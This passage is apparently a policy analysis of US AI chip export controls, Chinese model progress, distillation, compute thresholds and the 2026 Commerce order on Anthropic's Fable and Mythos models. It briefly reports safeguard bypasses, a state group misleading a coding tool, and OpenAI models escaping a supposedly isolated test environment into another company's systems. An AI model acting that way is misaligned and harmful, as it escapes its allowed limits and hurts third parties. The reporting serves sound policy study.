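| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

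Moonshot trained a far better model than GPT-4 with a fifth of the operations, because methods had improved so much since GPT-4. R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the computation, but this comparison favors R1 because it works through a problem at length before answering, and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch tested does not.

Training GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations as training Kimi K2 Thinking, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If American training runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Anthropic cited in its defence of the AI Diffusion Rule, a factor of 16 is about 20 months of growth (log 16 / log 5 = 1.7 years). Yet Kimi K2 Thinking's score was about seven months behind. Chinese developers were much further behind in computing power than in model quality.

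### DeepSeek

Both sides of the argument over chip controls use DeepSeek as their main example. The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained further in step-by-step reasoning, a month later. Both relied on Nvidia's H800 chips (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until late 2023, so DeepSeek did not need smuggled chips to train either model.

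According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure covers only the computing time for V3's final training run, though many commentators took it as the cost of building the model. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the extra training for R1. At $25,000 a chip, buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $51 million. The figure is still impressive, because the final run needed only about a sixth of the operations OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

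DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on high-end chips was. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results, because their training methods and use of data were less efficient. DeepSeek closed much of that efficiency gap within months, but his remark about chips is good evidence that the controls were hurting a leading Chinese developer.

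Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew the same conclusion in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, so at that rate it should have cost between a third and a half as much. V3 was therefore roughly what he would have expected, although DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to achieve it. He argued that American companies could use the same savings and had more chips, so they would stay ahead as long as China could not buy millions of chips for the next generation. Amodei has an interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

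Critics concluded that the controls had backfired. Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Jin and colleagues found that China's research shifted towards making models smaller and cheaper to run after the 2022 controls, which is some evidence that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on. They call this only an association, and researchers had other reasons to want cheaper models.

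Even if scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, the critics would still have to show that this helped it more than having fewer chips hurt it. A company that can train a good model on 2,048 H800s could probably train a better one on 20,000. DeepSeek might have been less careful with a larger supply, but its engineers would still have known the methods they had already developed when more chips arrived.

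DeepSeek's later experience with Chinese chips also supports Liang. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek then adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it had also used them for some of the training. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" could mean the first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words, or the later adjustments, which take far less computing. Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips.

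### Copying American models through their answers

A developer can also make up for a shortage of chips through distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar replies. It needs less computation because the stronger model's developer has already done much of what is required to find good answers.

BIS's chip rules do not stop Chinese companies from sending questions to American models over the internet. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and the White House made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July 2026. If those accusations are true, distillation, and not just access to chips, helps explain why Chinese models stay close to American ones.

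The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation also explains why K3 did so well on general tests and so poorly on hacking. A developer can copy only the answers it gets, and American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks. Moonshot may also have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

Distillation is more useful for keeping up than for getting ahead, because someone else has to build the better model first. A company that uses it also still needs chips to train its own model and run it for customers. American developers could make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, which would probably hinder it more than another limit on chip speed.

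### Whether the controls sped up China's chip industry

Huang's complaint that the controls encouraged Chinese competitors is partly right. Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and may make three times as many in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run some popular models and are starting to train others.

Huawei's new customers could help it improve its software, which has been one of its greatest weaknesses. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Developers who have to use it will find and report its faults, much as American AI companies helped Nvidia improve CUDA. Chinese developers may also share more about their models with Huawei than American ones would with a supplier, since many of them publish their weights anyway. Epoch AI thinks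 this could make Ascend chips better than their specifications suggest, but that the process has barely begun.

But BIS also restricted the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need, so Huawei has plenty of willing customers and not enough good chips to sell them. Even if China's memory production grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which Epoch considers optimistic, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

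China also probably would not have kept relying on Nvidia even if the United States had allowed it. Jin and colleagues note that technological self-reliance was already a national priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016. When the United States offered the H20 and then the H200, Chinese officials discouraged or restricted purchases. The controls probably made Chinese developers switch to domestic chips sooner than they wanted to, but the Chinese government was also pushing them to switch.

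Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chips had largely overcome the American restrictions. China may well become more self-sufficient, in that Chinese chips make up a larger share of those it uses. But that share would rise even if Huawei's output stayed the same and foreign supplies fell, which would leave China with less computing power.

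### What China might have had without the controls

Nvidia's past sales give a rough estimate of how much computing power China may have lost because of the controls. In 2022, before most of the restrictions, Chinese customers provided 21 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If they bought the same share of its AI chips in 2026, they would get about 4.8 million H100-equivalents, more than five times Huawei's expected output. Without the controls, they might still buy less than that, because the 21 per cent includes gaming chips, and American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They therefore could not have matched American spending for long without help from investors or the state.

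Forecasts about the H200 suggest a similar scale. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, about four times IFP's estimate of China's output that year. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Both organisations argue for tight controls, but their estimates fit the independent evidence that China produces little computing power of its own.

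It is harder to say what Chinese developers would have done with the extra chips. They could have trained larger models and run more experiments, which might have narrowed the seven-month gap. The models of 2023 and 2024 can't settle this, because their developers could still use H800s or chips bought before the controls. The full restrictions have applied for a much shorter time, and smugglers and foreign data centres have weakened them.

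The clearest effect may be on the number of people Chinese companies can serve. A company trains a model once, but has to run it again for every question a user asks. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word, and each weight takes about two operations. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the daily total would be:

10⁸ × 10⁴ × 2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ = 7.4 × 10²² operations

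DeepSeek would then use as many operations every 46 days as it needed to train V3. Chips also run models less efficiently than they train them, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. If they ran at 10 per cent of their peak speed, serving those users would take about 8,700 H800s running constantly, more than four times as many as DeepSeek used for training.

Chinese chips are better suited to this work than to training, because it depends less on fast connections between chips and more on memory speed, where Huawei is less far behind. Epoch thinks the Ascend 950DT may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But the 950DT needs scarce HBM, so Huawei can't make very many.

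In *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, Miller (2025) proposes judging the controls by China's share of the AI infrastructure market as well as by the quality of its chips and models. This is sensible because a country can have excellent models but too few chips to run them for many customers. Chinese developers have partly avoided this problem by publishing their models' weights, which lets users run the models on their own chips. However, the developers earn nothing from much of this use, and they need revenue to train their next models.

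## Whether training compute is a good stand-in for military danger

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026), of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that US officials have wrongly assumed an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. If the most dangerous uses need very little computing power, they argue, chip controls could leave Chinese developers short of it and still do little about military AI.

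### How a measure became the aim

One argument starts from the premise that the United States never settled what harm it wanted to prevent. The White House warned about weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks, and the Commerce Department wrote limits on chips and training operations. Neither specified what a model would have to be able to do to count as a weapon.

BIS has published long lists of the uses it fears, but the lists don't define when a model becomes too dangerous. For example, BIS worried that models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, but it didn't specify how much help, or on which tasks, would be too much. Without that definition, nobody could show that a particular model was too dangerous or that a particular chip sale was harmless.

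According to Gupta and Reddie, compute then filled the gap. The scaling laws that Anthropic cited in defending the AI Diffusion Rule had made compute look decisive. The scholar Ben Buchanan described data, algorithms and compute as the three inputs to AI, and argued that compute gave the United States the most lasting advantage, because few companies make advanced chips and governments can stop their export. Buchanan's argument was about which input a government can control, but officials went on to use compute as a measure of danger. The clearest example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which described dangerous abilities but set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations.

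In the last step, limiting compute became the aim, and officials could bargain over it. Anyone who wants to relax a rule meant to stop models that can design a nerve agent has to show that the danger is small, but if the rule is meant to keep chips above a certain speed out of a country, the argument can move to market share and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie cite the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce justified without discussing the weapons the rule was supposed to prevent, and the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for a share of the revenue.

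Those two cases fit the description well, but they don't show that a clearer definition would have changed the outcome. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 for a fairly specific reason, the risk that buyers would put the chips in supercomputers, but it let sales resume three months later. A president who wants a trade deal can bargain away a well-defined control too. Vague aims also make it easier to tighten a rule, as BIS did in November 2026 with rented computing power.

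### Small models on modest hardware

Gupta and Reddie's best example is Ukraine, whose armed forces are using large numbers of AI models with only millions of weights each, compared with billions in most large language models. The Ukrainian models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for robots and other machines, which the researchers describe as roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. If that ratio holds for TPP, the H200's score of 15,832 implies a score of about 1,130 for the Orin. That is below 1,600, the lowest score at which BIS restricts even very dense data-centre chips.

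The example concerns running a model, and the chip controls mainly aim at training. But training a model this small is cheap as well. Suppose a target detector needs 10 billion operations to examine one image, and its makers train it on 100,000 images, going through the whole set 100 times. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as examining it, so the total is:

3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵ × 10² = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations

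One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would finish the training run in 13 minutes, and a chip 14 times slower would take about three hours. The 10²⁶-operation threshold is more than 300 million times the compute this run needs. No plausible limit on data-centre chips could keep an army from training such a detector.

Their next example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. This is weaker evidence, because a dataset shows that someone wanted such a detector, but not that a weapon uses one or that the detector would work at sea in bad weather against a crew trying to hide their ship.

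Gupta and Reddie also mention AI systems for drug discovery, which researchers have used to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, including many missing from official watchlists. Anyone who wanted to poison people with one of these compounds would still have to make it, which depends more on laboratories and ingredients than on computing.

They also point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, such as DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with US rules. This example differs from the others because DeepSeek's H800s were as powerful as the H100 by BIS's own measure. R1 is therefore good evidence that BIS set its 2022 limits badly, but it doesn't show that developers can do without powerful chips.

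The examples show that some military AI needs so little computing power that chip limits will never affect it. Gupta and Reddie also argue that such systems matter most in a war between major powers, because a drone costing thousands of dollars can destroy equipment costing millions. That may be right, but their examples cover only one side of the comparison. They don't measure what an army would gain from using the best general-purpose model for hacking or planning. Gupta and Reddie accept that compute has some relevance, but describe compute thresholds as an unstable substitute for defining and testing the danger. This narrower claim is much easier to defend than the claim that the danger of large models is an illusion.

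### What can be said for compute

Officials can count chips before anyone uses them to train a model. A chip has a published speed, a manufacturer and a shipping address, so BIS can calculate its TPP, decide whether to license its export and later ask the exporter where it went. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

Testers can measure what a model does only after someone has built it, and a Chinese developer has no duty to give its models to American testers first. Withholding chips is one of the few measures that can work before a model is built.

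But a count of chips is useful only if dangerous abilities increase with computing power. The best evidence that they do comes from cyber security. AISI, which has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, reports that closed models from the leading developers have consistently done best. It also measures progress by how long a cyber task a model can complete on its own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. If d is the doubling time in months, the length grows each year by a factor of:

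2^(12/d)

That is 2.8 times a year at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI does not yet know whether they mark a new trend.

AISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supports the same conclusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives many of the results. In a test of 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the average for the leading American models at 76.2 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

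K3 came closer in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance.

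Developers make similar claims about their own models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Companies have reason to make their products sound powerful, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some public warnings about AI also serve to attract investment. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure is harder to dismiss as advertising. The company said that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, found an unknown flaw and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

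These results suggest that the strongest general models lead in one militarily useful ability. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from compute, because none of the tests compared models that differed only in training compute. The companies with the most chips also have experienced engineers, good data and a commercial reason to train heavily on programming. The tests also provide little evidence about missile guidance or battle planning, which BIS had listed alongside cyber attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski say that even in cyber security, the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

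### Why a fixed threshold covers less each year

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If better methods reduce the number of operations needed by a factor r every year, then after t years a developer can produce the same ability with:

C = 10²⁶ / r^t

Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that costs fall fourfold each year, and the table assumes that the number of operations falls at the same rate. The last column shows how long the training would take on 757 H100s, the rental limit under the November 2026 rule.

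| Years after the ability first appears | Operations needed | Days on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3,860 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 965 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 241 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 60 |

Three years of progress shortens a job from more than ten years to two months. If the time required only halved each year, the same reduction would take six years.

Developers also use more compute for training every year, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers more models, even as it misses more of those with the ability that first caused concern. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover a growing number of ordinary models. Raising it to follow the most advanced models might help the US stay ahead of China, but would do nothing about an ability that was already dangerous.

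Open-weight models weaken the threshold further, because nobody has to repeat the training and a user needs only enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141:

2,800 / 141 = about 20 H200s

A user would need some extra memory for the work itself, but three servers with eight chips each should be enough, and orders that small are easy to smuggle. Attacks can also be cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested the best public models of early 2026 on a simulated attack against a large company and found that a full attempt cost about £65. No model completed the attack, but the best one got through more than half of it.

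K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive operations in the British and American tests. Open models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, so limits on training can delay the spread of an ability but probably not prevent it. A delay is still useful in cyber security if defenders use the time to find and repair flaws with the better model. It would be less useful against a new chemical weapon, because a software update can't protect people from one.

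### The order on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government restricted a model itself. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic, they share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A count of training operations would be the same for both, although Mythos 5 was far easier to misuse.

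On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

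The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's title on war and national defence, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

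The stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Lutnick gave no facts to support this, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics.

Anthropic later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cyber security executives and experts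 supported its position in an open letter. If they were right, the bypass gave a foreign spy only what was already available elsewhere.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said other departments had not reviewed the order because this kind of letter did not require it. The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters. The dispute is a reason to examine the official explanation carefully, but it doesn't prove that the government had another motive.

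Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 after deciding that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

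By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in the final letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement but did not define what would lead it to do so.

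Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat answering a customer's questions as releasing the technology, because the customer never receives the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR does not treat showing that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The order's worldwide scope is harder to justify, because the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order applied equally to Canadian civilians. An Anthropic customer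 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

The episode complicates Gupta and Reddie's argument. Officials looked at what a model could do instead of how much compute it had used, roughly as Gupta and Reddie recommend. But the officials still stated no standard for danger, and they ended the dispute by negotiating with the company. Compute thresholds therefore can't be the only reason that security controls turn into bargaining.

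Supporters of chip controls also face a difficulty, because a foreign spy can use an American model without owning any advanced chips. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had manipulated its coding tool to spy on about 30 organisations. Denying the group chips would have made no difference to the campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski report an estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

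### Chips, models or uses

A government can try to control the chips that train a model, access to the model, or what people do with it.

| Target | What officials can check | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Speed, number, buyer and first destination | Small weapons models, smuggled chips, published weights and foreign users of American models |
| Models | Performance on dangerous tasks, strength of safeguards, who has an account | Foreign models that nobody submits for testing, stolen copies and abilities the tests overlook |
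| Uses | Requests made through a company's own service, public military contracts | Secret work and anything a user runs on its own computers |

Controlling how models are used is the most direct approach, since the harm comes from what people do with them. It also depends most on someone being able to monitor that use. The spies who misused Anthropic's coding tool told it that they were doing defensive testing. Anthropic still caught them because they were using its service. If they had downloaded an open model and run it on three servers of their own, nobody else would have seen their requests.

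Controls on models work best when the models are closed and their developers cooperate. CAISI could test Fable 5's safeguards because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic says the testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. American officials cannot require Moonshot to give them such access, though they can test its models once they are public. A limit on foreign customers also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an American company's own test.

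Gupta and Reddie want officials to start with the harm an AI system could cause. They would treat a system as a weapon if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it can already do either, whatever its developer intended. CAISI would run realistic tests of tasks such as finding software flaws, designing toxic molecules and recognising targets, and the Commerce Department would adjust its limits to match the results. Officials would then have a stated task against which to judge a restriction, which they have lacked since 2022. This approach would not exempt the largest models, because a model that can produce working attacks on unknown software flaws meets the definition.

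Gupta and Reddie want Commerce to update its thresholds immediately if tests show that mid-range chips are enough for a dangerous task. This becomes difficult when the task needs very little hardware. In their own Ukrainian example, Commerce would have to require licences for the small computers inside ordinary robots, and an army could still train a target detector on one of them in an afternoon. It would be more sensible to accept that chip controls can't help with target recognition. The controls have a better chance against the most advanced hacking models, which so far have come from companies with very large clusters, but they can only delay such models. BIS has never separated the dangers on its lists according to whether chip controls can help.
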